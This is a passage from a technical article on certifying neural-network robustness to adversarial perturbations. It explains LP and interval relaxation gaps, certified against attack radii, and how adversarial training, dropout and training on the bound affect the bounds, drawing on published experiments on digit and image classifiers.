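Verification can cover the deployed computation if that computation is predictable. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds when it follows the deployed network's precision, rounding and order of additions. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds are not guaranteed to be valid, and its authors suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes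 the error.

Another approach is to verify the program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without added models of mathematical library functions, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. In the same setting, only PeSCo made the dangerous error of declaring false properties true, which amounts to a false certificate, and it did so in 10 cases.

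*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) concerns certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes.

### What a certificate does not cover

Even a numerically sound certificate covers only its perturbation set, so it does not rule out errors under larger changes or other kinds of change. Wong and Kolter mention an attack that fooled face-recognition software with specially made glasses, which change a few pixels a great deal. They regard the choice of perturbations to guard against as a largely open problem.

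Each certificate also applies to only one original input. A network may be provably robust at one photograph of a cat and fail at the next. A high certified accuracy doesn't show which new inputs are safe, so each one needs its own certificate.

A certificate for the "true" label does not prove that the label was assigned correctly. If a person labelled a handwritten 7 as a 1, positive bounds for every other class prove that the network classifies the image as a 1 throughout the perturbation set, and the image counts towards certified accuracy.

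## What margin size says about tightness

The LP bound, the worst-case margin and the relaxation gap are tied together by the definition of the gap:

LP bound = worst-case margin − relaxation gap

A solver returns only the bound, which equals the worst-case margin minus the relaxation gap. A bound of 0.5 could come from an exact relaxation of a network whose worst-case margin is 0.5, or from a relaxation with a gap of 49.5 on a network whose worst-case margin is 50.

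If the bound is positive, the gap must be smaller than the worst-case margin, so the relaxation was tight enough to certify that input against that rival. The size of the gap is still unknown, because the worst-case margin is unknown too.

One ordinary run of the network is enough to put an upper limit on the gap between the worst-case margin and the LP bound. The worst-case margin cannot exceed the margin at the original input, so the gap is at most that original margin minus the LP bound. In the example network at (0, 0) with b = 3.5 and ε = 0.01, the original margin over B is 3.5 and the LP bound is 3.47, so the gap is at most 0.03. The true gap is 0.01. With ε = 1, the LP bound falls to 0.5 and the limit on the gap rises to 3, while the true gap is 1. So an LP bound close to the original margin is good evidence of tightness, but knowing only that the bound is positive is weak evidence.

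### Counting certificates to compare methods

Positive bounds are most useful for comparing two methods on the same network, inputs and ε. The worst-case margins are then fixed, so a higher bound means a smaller gap. If one method's bound is at least as high as another's for every input and rival, it certifies every input that the other certifies, and possibly more. For example, LP-ALL can never certify fewer inputs than LP-GREEDY. The robust-error comparison by Salman and colleagues relies on counts of certified inputs.

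The count changes only when a bound crosses zero. Raising every bound from −10 to −0.1 would remove most of the gap without producing any new certificates. The choice of ε therefore affects how different two methods appear. In the example with b = 1, interval arithmetic and the linear program give different verdicts only for ε between 1/4 and 1/3, even though the LP bound for B is higher by ε throughout.

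Averaging the difference between the two methods' bounds avoids this threshold effect. The worst-case margin cancels when one bound is subtracted from the other, leaving exactly the difference between the two gaps, so we can measure how much tighter one method is than the other without knowing how loose either is.

For some pairs of methods, neither always gives the tighter bound. CROWN's area rule and Fast-Lin's parallel lines, for example, are each tighter on some inputs. Counting certified inputs therefore shows only which method certified more of a given test set at a given ε.

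### Why the count fails across networks

Comparing two networks is different because the worst-case margin changes as well. Take three versions of the example network that differ only in the constant b, with ε = 1 and B as the rival:

| b | Worst-case margin | LP bound | Gap | Result of the LP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | Inconclusive; the network is vulnerable |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Inconclusive; the network is robust |
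| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Certified |

The three relaxations are equally tight, since the gap is 1 in every row. Only the third gives a positive bound, because A's lead is larger there, not because the relaxation is tighter.

Ranking two relaxations by the sign of their bounds can put the looser one first. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 with a gap of 2 for b = 5, while the linear program gives a bound of −0.5 with a gap of 1 for b = 2.5. Interval arithmetic is looser here but produces the certificate because the network with b = 5 is more robust.

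At b = 2.5, the worst-case margins over rivals B and C are both 0.5. The relaxation is exact for C, so its LP bound is also 0.5 and the linear program certifies the network against C but not against B. Since the worst-case margins are equal, the different verdicts are due entirely to the relaxation.

An exact bound can also be negative. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two inputs and four hidden ReLUs that computes x2 − |x1| and uses the sign to choose between two classes. At the input (0.1, 0.42), the result is 0.32. With ε = 0.2, its minimum is 0.22 − 0.3 = −0.08, so the prediction is not robust.

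Two of the ReLUs compute the positive and negative parts of x1, and both are unstable here. Their upper edges are 0.75x1 + 0.075 and −0.25x1 + 0.075. The sum of these edges, 0.5x1 + 0.15, is at most 0.3. The relaxed bound is therefore also −0.08, so the gap is zero.

Certified accuracy is still a reasonable way to choose a network. Each certificate is valid, so a network with more of them has more inputs proved safe. But higher certified accuracy doesn't imply that the network's relaxation is tighter.

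### The scale of the scores

The size of a margin also depends on the units of the scores, which are arbitrary. Multiplying the final layer's weights and constants by 10 multiplies every score by 10. For b = 2.5 and ε = 1, the worst-case margin over B goes from 0.5 to 5, the LP bound from −0.5 to −5 and the gap from 1 to 10. The network's predictions and the result of the LP test stay the same, but A's softmax probability at the original input rises from 86% to almost 100%.

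A gap of 10 in one network and 1 in another therefore does not show which relaxation is tighter, and a certified margin of 50 does not imply more robustness than a margin of 5.

Dividing the gap by the original margin removes the effect of scale, so the result for b = 2.5 is 40% with or without the multiplication. But the percentage still depends on b. It is 67% for b = 1.5 and 29% for b = 3.5, although the hidden layer and its relaxation are identical. Dividing by the worst-case margin is worse, because the percentage becomes very large when that margin is near zero and meaningless when it is negative.

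The widths of the pre-activation intervals have the same weakness. If a hidden layer's weights and constants are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's incoming weights are divided by 10, the hidden layer's intervals become ten times as wide, but every score and the LP bound stay the same.

### Certified radii

The scale of the scores does not affect the certified radius, because the radius is a distance in the input rather than a difference between scores. For b = 3 and rival B, the example network is robust up to ε = 1.5. The linear program proves robustness up to 1, and interval arithmetic up to 0.75. At each method's limit, its bound is zero. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes none of these radii.

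The exact radius is b/2 and the LP radius is b/3, so the ratio of exact to LP radius is 1.5 for every value of b. The three networks in the table therefore get the same rating, as they should. For interval arithmetic the ratio is 2.

Like the LP bound, the certified radius alone does not show how much of the result is due to the network's robustness and how much to the bound's tightness. Wong and Kolter used Newton's method to find the largest certifiable ε for each test digit. For correctly classified digits, it was typically about 0.007 under ordinary training and about 0.1 under their robust training. The increase could come from a more robust network, a tighter bound or both. Separating these effects requires a second measurement, such as the radius at which an attack succeeds.

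*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) uses "robustness margin" to mean the size of the smallest adversarial change, which is a radius and not a difference between scores.

### Comparing the bound with an exact or a cheaper one

For a small network, the best measure of tightness is the gap between the worst-case margin and the LP bound. A complete verifier can compute the worst-case margin, but it has to minimise the margin fully. A verifier that stops once it knows the sign can settle robustness without finding the minimum.

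A mixed-integer solver that reaches its time limit still gives a range for the minimum margin, from its proven lower bound to the lowest margin it has found. Suppose that for b = 2.5 and ε = 1 this range is 0.2 to 0.9. The LP bound for B is −0.5, so the gap between the LP bound and the minimum is 0.7 to 1.4.

For larger networks, some papers compare the linear program with a dual bound that takes less computation. Wong and Kolter did this for their digit classifier by solving the linear program exactly. The bound from their backward pass was extremely tight on the robustly trained network, and less so on ordinary and untrained ones. "Tight" here means close to the linear program's minimum, so the comparison measures how much tightness a user loses by skipping the LP solver, but not how loose the linear program itself is. For rival B, the backward pass and the linear program both give b −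 3ε, so their difference is zero even though both are ε below the worst-case margin.

The comparison can also miss loose pre-activation bounds if both methods use the same ones. In the earlier example with class E, the backward pass gave b − 4 and an exact final linear program with the same pre-activation bounds gave b − 3. These differ by only 1, but the worst-case margin was b, so the backward pass was 4 too low.

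Comparing the LP bound with one that takes less computation is still the right way to decide whether an LP solver is worth its computing time. The comparison should not serve as evidence that a failed certificate reflects a real vulnerability.

### Running the program's input through the real network

Zhu and colleagues propose a check that needs no exact solver. The linear program gives both its minimum and the perturbed input that attains it. Running this input through the real network gives a real margin, and subtracting the LP bound from that margin gives an upper limit on the gap. The limit holds because the worst-case margin cannot exceed the real margin at any permitted input.

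For rival B, the linear program reaches its minimum, b − 3ε, at the input (ε, 0). The real network gives z1 = z2 = ε there, so the real margin is b − 2ε and the difference is ε. Here the limit equals the true gap. The program reaches the same minimum everywhere on the right-hand edge of the square, and the real margin is b − 2ε along that whole edge, so the result does not depend on which point the solver returns.

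For rival C, the only minimiser is the input (ε, ε). The LP bound and the real margin are both b − 2ε there, so the bound is exact. This resembles what Zhang calls an exact certificate, which gives both a lower bound and a perturbation that attains it.

Zhu and colleagues designed their check for Fast-Lin and CROWN, where the backward pass supplies the input directly. Each coordinate moves up by ε if its number ν̂ is positive and down by ε if it is negative. For B, ν̂ is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so this gives the right-hand edge of the square.

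When ν̂ is zero for an input coordinate, that coordinate can take any value in its range, and the choice can change the result of the check. For C with parallel lines, ν̂ is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so x2 must be ε but x1 is free. The bound is b − 2ε whichever x1 is chosen, and it is exact. Yet the check gives a difference of 0 at (ε, ε), ε at (0, ε) and 2ε at (−ε, ε). A positive difference therefore doesn't prove that the bound is loose, although a difference of zero does prove that it is exact.

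An attack can tighten the limit. Starting PGD at (0, ε) raises x1 to ε, which lowers the real margin to b − 2ε and its difference from the LP bound to zero. More generally, the limit is the lowest margin found at any permitted input minus the LP bound, whether that input came from the linear program, an attack or random sampling. Using the original input gives the crude limit described at the start of this section.

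The smallest possible limit on the gap is the gap itself, but finding it requires the real network's worst perturbation. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is the hard problem relaxation was meant to avoid. They also warn that a small gap does not indicate robustness, since the real margin and the relaxed bound can both fall while the gap between them shrinks. In their four-ReLU example, the gap is zero but the prediction is vulnerable.

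They also give a condition that guarantees exactness. It applies to each unstable ReLU's pre-activation at the input that the backward pass chooses. If the backward pass used the ReLU's upper edge, this pre-activation must equal l or u, where the edge meets the ReLU's graph. If it used the lower line, the pre-activation must be 0. When every unstable ReLU meets the condition, the real network can produce the relaxed solution.

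This explains why their example is exact while B is not. Their two unstable ReLUs receive x1 and −x1, so when one pre-activation is at its upper limit, the other is at its lower limit. For B, both outputs lie on the upper edge. At (ε, ε), the first pre-activation is at its upper limit of 2ε, but the second is 0, where the upper edge is farthest above the ReLU graph.

### Attack radii compared with certified radii

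Exact solvers are too slow for many networks, but an attack can still give an upper bound on the exact radius. The exact radius lies between the certified radius and the attack radius, which is the smallest ε at which PGD finds an adversarial example. The attack radius divided by the certified radius is therefore at least 1, and a value near 1 shows that both are close to the exact radius. A large ratio can result from a weak attack, a loose bound or both. If PGD first succeeded at ε = 2 in the example with b = 3, the ratio for the linear program would be 2, although the exact radius is only 1.5 times the certified one.

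Salman and colleagues made this comparison in 2019. They estimated the smallest damaging perturbation for each of ten random test images of handwritten digits and ten small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They used 27 networks for the digits and 12 for the photographs. Some networks were trained normally, some adversarially with PGD, and the rest on Wong and Kolter's bound. Both robust training methods used ε = 0.1 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

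To find the attack radius for each image, the researchers raised ε when PGD failed and lowered it when PGD succeeded, until ε changed by less than 0.00001. They found three certified radii with the same kind of search, using LP-GREEDY, LP-LAST and LP-ALL, but raised ε when certification succeeded and lowered it when certification failed. They then reported how far each certified radius fell short of the attack radius, as a percentage of the attack radius. The attack radius is twice the certified radius when the shortfall is 50%, and five times the certified radius when it is 80%.

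On the digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack radii were 1.5 to 5 times the certified ones, which fits the median shortfalls for LP-ALL, the tightest of the three methods. For LP-GREEDY, the median shortfall reached about 85% on two networks, a factor of roughly 6.5. On the digit networks trained on the bound, the factor for LP-ALL was between 1.2 and 1.45.

These are the results for a small convolutional network and for a fully connected network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons:

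| Network and training | Mean LP-GREEDY radius | Mean LP-ALL radius | Mean PGD radius | Median LP-ALL shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 61% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 44% |
| Small convolutional, trained on the bound | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 26% |
| Nine hidden layers, ordinary | 0.0126 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 63% |
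| Nine hidden layers, adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 79% |

The last two rows are direct evidence against judging tightness across networks by the certified radius or the number of positive margins. Adversarial training increased the nine-layer network's certified radius by about 70%, but the attack radius almost tripled, so the shortfall grew from 63% to 79%. At ε = 0.02, the adversarially trained network would probably have more certificates, even though its relaxation is looser.

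The table also shows that LP-ALL gained little over LP-GREEDY despite needing much more computation. On the ordinarily trained convolutional network, it raised the mean certified radius by 26%, which closed only about a tenth of the gap between the LP-GREEDY radius and the attack radius. Salman and colleagues conclude that even the best layerwise relaxation does not close the gap.

On the photographs, the attack radii are reported to be 1.5 to 2 times the certified radii, and the medians for LP-ALL correspond to factors between about 1.3 and 2.1. Training on the bound had no consistent advantage on these images. For the small convolutional network, the certified radius fell short of the attack radius by a median of 43% with training on the bound, 44% with ordinary training and 25% with adversarial training.

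They repeated the experiment on ten untrained networks with random weights. They describe the attack radii as 2 to 3 times the certified ones, but the LP-ALL medians give factors from about 1.7 to 4.1. Relaxations can therefore be loose even on untrained networks.

The experiment used only ten images per network, too few to support fine comparisons between networks. To save computation, the LP-LAST and LP-ALL searches stopped once ε changed by less than 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, so they could not reliably detect smaller improvements. In the third row of the table, for instance, the LP-ALL radius exceeds the LP-GREEDY radius by exactly 5%. PGD may also have missed smaller adversarial perturbations, in which case the relaxations are tighter than the shortfalls suggest.

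### How ε and unstable ReLUs drive the gap

A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable and enlarges the triangles of those that are already unstable. Wong and Kolter give both as reasons their relaxation weakens at larger perturbations. The gap also depends on where the input lies. In the example network, both pre-activations are 0 at (0, 0), so both ReLUs are unstable for any positive ε, and the gap for B is ε.

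At (2, 0), both pre-activations are 2, and neither ReLU can switch off until ε exceeds 1, so the LP bound is exact up to that point. For larger ε, the worst-case margin over B is b − 4 − 2ε and the LP bound is b − 3 − 3ε, so the gap is ε − 1. With b = 10 and ε = 1.5, the worst-case margin is 3 and the LP bound is 2.5, a gap of 0.5. At (0, 0) with the same ε, the gap is 1.5.

For a network with one hidden layer, the triangles give an upper limit on the gap before anyone solves the program. Each triangle's greatest height above the ReLU's graph is −ul/(u − l), and it matters only if the output has a negative weight m in the margin. The gap is therefore at most the sum of

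|m| × (−ul)/(u − l)

over the unstable ReLUs with negative weights. At (0, 0) each triangle has height ε, so the limit is 2ε for B and ε for C. The true gaps are ε and 0. In deeper networks this sum is not a valid limit, because later layers can magnify the error from earlier ones.

The formula also shows why the gap can grow faster than ε. Suppose a layer has 100 ReLUs whose pre-activations at the original input are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the perturbation can shift each of them by up to 1 in either direction. About 10 ReLUs are then unstable, with an average triangle height of 1/3, for a total of about 3.3. If ε doubles, the possible shift doubles to 2. About 20 ReLUs are then unstable, with an average height of 2/3, so the total height quadruples to about 13.3. The growth slows only when most of the ReLUs are already unstable.

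However, the number of unstable ReLUs is only a rough guide to the gap. The bounds for B and C at (0, 0) involve the same two unstable ReLUs, yet only the bound for B is loose. One reason, identified by Salman and colleagues, is that the relaxation treats each neuron's range separately and so loses information about how neurons in the same layer vary together. In the example network, the triangles' upper edges use only the separate limits of −2ε and 2ε, although the two pre-activations can never both reach 2ε. Adding the single constraint z1 + z2 ≤ 2ε would make the bound for B exact, with both ReLUs still unstable.

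## How training changes the bound: dropout, adversarial training and training on the bound

The weights learned in training determine both the worst-case margin and the relaxation gap, so a training method can improve the LP bound by raising the margin, shrinking the gap, or both. Dropout is not designed to do either. Adversarial training aims to raise the margin. Training on the bound aims to raise the margin and shrink the gap, but it usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly.

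### Dropout

Dropout is turned off before the linear program is built, so it can affect the bound only through the trained weights. Salman and colleagues, Tjeng and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues all compare networks from different training methods, but none of them compares networks that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. Any account of how dropout affects the LP bound is therefore conjecture, and only small calculations support the one given here.

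Dropout averages the training loss over random masks, not over perturbed inputs, so there is no direct reason for it to raise the worst-case margin. In the example network, both hidden outputs are zero at (0, 0), so every mask gives the same scores. Dropout therefore does not change the loss at that input, whatever the scores are elsewhere in the square.

The effect on the gap is harder to predict. Dropout discourages reliance on any single unit, so training may spread one unit's contribution over several. Suppose training replaces a hidden unit of outgoing weight m with ten copies of weight m/10. At a dropout rate of one half, this cuts the random variation in the unit's contribution to about a third. Once dropout is removed, the scores and the worst-case margin are the same as before, and so is the LP bound, since all ten copies have the same triangle. But if the original ReLU was unstable,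 all ten copies are too, so a higher count of unstable ReLUs after dropout training would not prove that the gap had grown.

Srivastava and colleagues also observed that dropout makes hidden activations sparser, so that fewer units are strongly active on any one input. This might tighten the bound, because a ReLU that is off over the whole perturbation set adds no error to the relaxation. But pre-activations of −0.01 and −5 both give an output of zero, and only the second is likely to stay negative over the whole set.

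A fair test of dropout's effect on the bound would compare several pairs of trained networks that differ only in their dropout rate, counting unstable ReLUs and certified inputs at the same ε after removing the dropout layers. It would also need an attack or an exact verifier to separate changes in the margins from changes in the gap between the margins and the bound.

### What adversarial training leaves alone

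Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training input and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the perturbed input the attack finds. That loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss over the perturbation set, so the method minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, without using the relaxation.

A small change to the example network shows why this matters. Leave out class C, so that B is the only rival, and let the hidden layer be

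z1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

where w is between 0 and 1, and w = 1 gives the original hidden layer. Over the square around (0, 0), the score B = z1 + z2 still has a maximum of 2ε for every w, so the worst-case margin over B is always b − 2ε. The relaxation, however, depends on w. Each pre-activation runs from −(1 + w)ε to (1 + w)ε, and the upper edges of the two triangles add up to x1 + (1 + w)ε. This gives

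| Quantity | Value for rival B |
|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | b − 2ε |
| LP bound | b − (2 + w)ε |
| Interval bound | b − 2(1 + w)ε |
| Relaxation gap of the LP | wε |

When B is the only rival, adversarial training on this input does not change w, because a small change in w does not affect the loss at the worst perturbation. Training can raise the margin by increasing b, which raises the LP bound by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. It can also reduce the weights from z1 and z2 to the score B. Halving these weights halves the gap, so adversarial training may tighten the relaxation as a side effect.

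### The same digit network under three kinds of training

Salman and colleagues measured the combined effect on handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and training on Wong and Kolter's dual bound. The ε in the table is the test radius, and for the two robust methods it is also the training radius. The three rows for ordinary training therefore describe the same network.

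| Training | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact method | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
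| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| On the bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| On the bound | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

The PGD column gives a lower bound on the robust error, and the two LP columns give upper bounds. The exact method is the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, run with a time limit of one hour. For the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, some images were still undecided at the limit, so the result is a range. The verifier decided every image for the networks trained on the bound.

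Adversarial training lets the linear program certify more images. At ε = 0.03, the error that LP-ALL could not rule out fell from 65.70% to 10.04%. Much of this drop comes from larger worst-case margins, since the true robust error fell from at least 20.43% to at most 5.78%. LP-ALL also certified 94% or 95% of the robust images, against somewhere between 43% and 67% after ordinary training. This doesn't establish that the gap between the bound and the true worst-case margin shrank, because with a larger margin the bound can stay positive even if the gap is the same. In the same study, after adversarial training, the certified radii fell short of the attack radii by less on the small convolutional network and by more on the nine-layer one.

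At ε = 0.1 the linear program does much worse. PGD finds errors on 15.86% of the images, but LP-ALL guarantees only that the error is at most 61.59%. Much of that gap arises because the relaxation is loose. The exact method proved at least 65.63% of the images robust, while LP-ALL certified only 38.41%, so more than a quarter of the test images are provably robust but have no LP certificate.

The network trained on the bound at the same ε has an exact robust error of 14.45%, and LP-ALL gives an upper bound of 17.24%. It is easier to certify and slightly more robust than the adversarial network, whose robust error is at least 16.25%, but its clean accuracy is 0.76 percentage points lower. Training also affects whether an LP solver is worth running. At ε = 0.1, LP-ALL certifies almost 10% more of the test images than LP-GREEDY on the adversarial network, but only about 1% more on the network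 trained on the bound.

In the last three rows, the LP-ALL figure is within 1.2 percentage points of the true value, but the networks perform poorly. At ε = 0.4, the network misclassifies two-thirds of the unaltered digits. This is partly because the architecture is small. Tjeng and colleagues verified a convolutional network that had the same kind of training at ε = 0.2, and its clean error was 4.23% and its exact robust error 10.68%, compared with 15.72% and 36.33% here. Each row of the Salman table describes a single network, so the table doesn't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

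### Unstable ReLUs after each kind of training

The best clue to the difference comes from two digit classifiers with the same convolutional architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained adversarially and the other is Wong and Kolter's own network, trained on the dual bound. Tjeng and colleagues tested both at ε = 0.1:

| Average per image, or error rate | Adversarial | On the bound |
|---|---|---|
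| Clean error | 0.96% | 1.89% |
| PGD error | 4.10% | 4.11% |
| Exact robust error | 4.21–7.21% | 4.38% |
| Unstable ReLUs | 546 | 121 |
| ReLUs always on | 3,383 | 1,553 |
| ReLUs always off | 875 | 3,130 |
| Rival classes ruled out early | 3.14 | 6.57 |
| Verification time | 136 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

PGD attacks succeed equally often against the two networks, but the adversarially trained one has about 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs. Only unstable ReLUs can make the LP bound differ from the worst-case margin, so this plausibly explains why the relaxation is looser after adversarial training. The rival classes in the table are those whose highest possible score was already below the lowest possible score of another class, so the solver does not need to consider them.

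The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because Tjeng and colleagues also trained the adversarial network with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and pushes small weights towards zero. The penalty may have made the network easier to verify than adversarial training alone would have. In a separate test, they took a digit network with one hidden layer and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. The clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of images without a proof of robustness fell from 30.81% to 18.26% because the exact solver ran out of time less often.

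Training on the bound also limits the rise in unstable ReLUs that a larger ε would normally cause. Four networks with the convolutional architecture above, trained and tested at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, had on average 121, 116, 151 and 173 unstable ReLUs. At ε = 0.4, about 91% of the ReLUs were always on, which made the network close to linear over each perturbation set.

This stability holds only up to the training radius. When Tjeng and colleagues tested the network trained at ε = 0.1 at larger radii, the number of unstable ReLUs rose abruptly just beyond 0.102. The adversarially trained network showed no such jump. A low count at the training radius is therefore not evidence that the bound is tight at a larger radius.

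### Networks trained for a different certificate

A linear program can fail to certify a network on almost all images even when the network was trained for provable robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. One was trained on Wong and Kolter's LP-based bound and the other on a bound on the network's gradient, which limits how fast its scores can change. At ε = 0.1, the linear program failed to certify 22% of 1,000 test images for the first network and 97% for the second.

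A semidefinite relaxation, which takes more computation but relates the hidden units to one another, left only 20% of the second network's images uncertified, so at least 77% of the images were robust but had no LP certificate. The pre-activation bounds were exact because the network has only one hidden layer, so the triangles themselves caused the LP's failure to certify these images. On a typical input, about 75% of this network's hidden units could switch between on and off, compared with 20% in the LP-trained network.

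The gradient bound was just as specialised. It left 35% of the images uncertified on the network trained for it and 93% on the LP-trained one. If a certificate fails on a network trained with another method, we can conclude very little about that network's robustness.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers. The linear program certified none of the images, although PGD found errors on only 9% of them and the semidefinite relaxation guaranteed an error of at most 18%. This result looks worse for adversarial training than Salman's 61.59%, but the linear program here used interval arithmetic for its pre-activation bounds, which become loose after the first layer. The network was also trained at ε = 0.3 and tested at 0.1.

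### Training on the dual bound

Wong and Kolter put the bound itself into the training loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the true class. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it rises whenever a margin falls. Replacing each margin with its lower bound therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter call this upper bound the robust loss.

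In the original example network with b = 1 and ε = 0.4, both margins at (0, 0) are 1, and the ordinary loss is ln(1 + 2e⁻¹), or about 0.55. At the worst perturbation, (0.4, 0.4), both margins fall to 0.2 and the loss rises to 0.97. The dual bounds are −0.2 for B and 0.2 for C, so the robust loss is

ln(1 + e^0.2 + e^−0.2) ≈ 1.11

Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which is between 0.55 and 0.97. Training on the bound minimises the bound itself, 1.11, which can fall either because the worst-case loss decreases or because the relaxation becomes tighter.

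The robust loss can also be loose because it combines the worst margins for all rival classes, and the worst perturbation for one rival may differ from the worst for another. If no single input produces all these margins, the robust loss can exceed the worst-case loss even when every bound is exact.

Every step of the calculation is differentiable, including the pre-activation bounds, so ordinary gradient-based training works on the robust loss. In the network with the adjustable weight w, the LP bound is b − (2 + w)ε, so lowering w reduces the robust loss. At w = 0, both hidden units receive x1 alone and the gap disappears.

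That also stops the network from using x2. With b = 1.5 and w = 1, the input (0, 2) gives B a score of 2, which is higher than A's. Once w falls below 0.75, A's score is higher. If (0, 2) belongs to class B, the change that tightened the relaxation has made the network misclassify it. In practice, the loss at such training inputs pushes w back up, and training reaches a balance between accuracy and a tight relaxation.

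On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's method raised the clean error from 1.07% to 1.80%, but lowered the PGD error from 81.68% to 4.11% and the guaranteed error from 100% to 5.82%. The lower PGD error is evidence of larger worst-case margins.

Clean error rose much more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images the same size as the digit images, going from 9.36% to 21.73%. The PGD error was 31.63% and the guaranteed error was 34.53%. Training the digit network took about five hours on one graphics processor and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

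### Penalising the gap directly

The robust loss mixes the margin and the gap, so some researchers penalise looseness separately. Zhu and colleagues proposed two regularisers for this, based on the tightness checks described earlier. One penalises the difference between the relaxed bound and the real margin at the input that the backward pass produces. The other penalises unstable ReLUs whose pre-activations at that input differ from the values that make the relaxation exact. In their experiments, adding these terms to training raised certified accuracy.

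In the network with weight w, the first penalty at (0, 0) is exactly wε, so minimizing it reduces w without affecting b. The penalty can only supplement the robust loss, because it can be zero while the worst-case margin is negative. With w = 0, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, for example, the gap and the penalty are both zero, but the worst-case margin is −0.7.

Reducing the number of unstable ReLUs is a simpler target. Tjeng and colleagues suggest a regulariser that increases the number of stable ones. Salman and colleagues mention a 2019 method that trained networks to speed up exact verification, though they say it compromised the networks' performance. Another method, IBP-R, starts from adversarial training and adds a penalty on the area of the relaxations.

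### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In experiments, training on interval bounds, the loosest of the standard methods, produced better certified networks than training on tighter linear relaxations, although one would expect a tighter relaxation to give a better training loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, repeats Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that interval bounds change more smoothly and continuously as the weights change, which makes them easier to minimise by gradient steps.

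A tighter method can make the bound jump, as the original example network shows. Add a trainable constant t to the second pre-activation, so that h2 = x1 − x2 + t, and let b = 2.5 and ε = 1. CROWN's area rule uses a lower line of slope 0 when t is slightly negative and slope 1 when t is slightly positive. As t crosses zero, the bound on A − C drops from 0.5 to −0.5, although the network itself hardly changes. The interval bound is 0.5 on both sides. A gradient computed at a value of t just below zero does not reflect the drop. Parallel lines avoid this jump, but their slopes depend on the weights in every earlier layer, so the bound is a complicated function to minimise.

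The looseness of interval arithmetic may also help in training. In the network with weight w, the interval bound is b − 2(1 + w)ε, so it falls twice as fast as the LP bound when w rises. Training on the interval bound therefore pushes w harder towards 0, where both bounds are exact. This fits a finding, cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), that training on intervals makes interval propagation tighter while other methods do not. The paper also warns that too much of this pressure worsens the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

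So a relaxation that gives poor bounds on an arbitrary network can still give a good training loss, because the network adapts to it. The paradox does not carry over to verification, because for fixed weights a tighter valid bound never certifies fewer inputs. De Palma notes that complete verifiers tend to use tighter bounds for this reason, while interval arithmetic remains the usual choice for training. He also cites attempts to make tight relaxations usable for training, including one that smooths the loss with Gaussian noise.

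### Losses that combine attacks and bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss, and an interval bound overestimates it, often by a great deal. The leading methods train on something in between. Three of them do so in different ways:

- SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds over a small box around the input it found, instead of over the whole perturbation set.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss.
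- CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes the loss.

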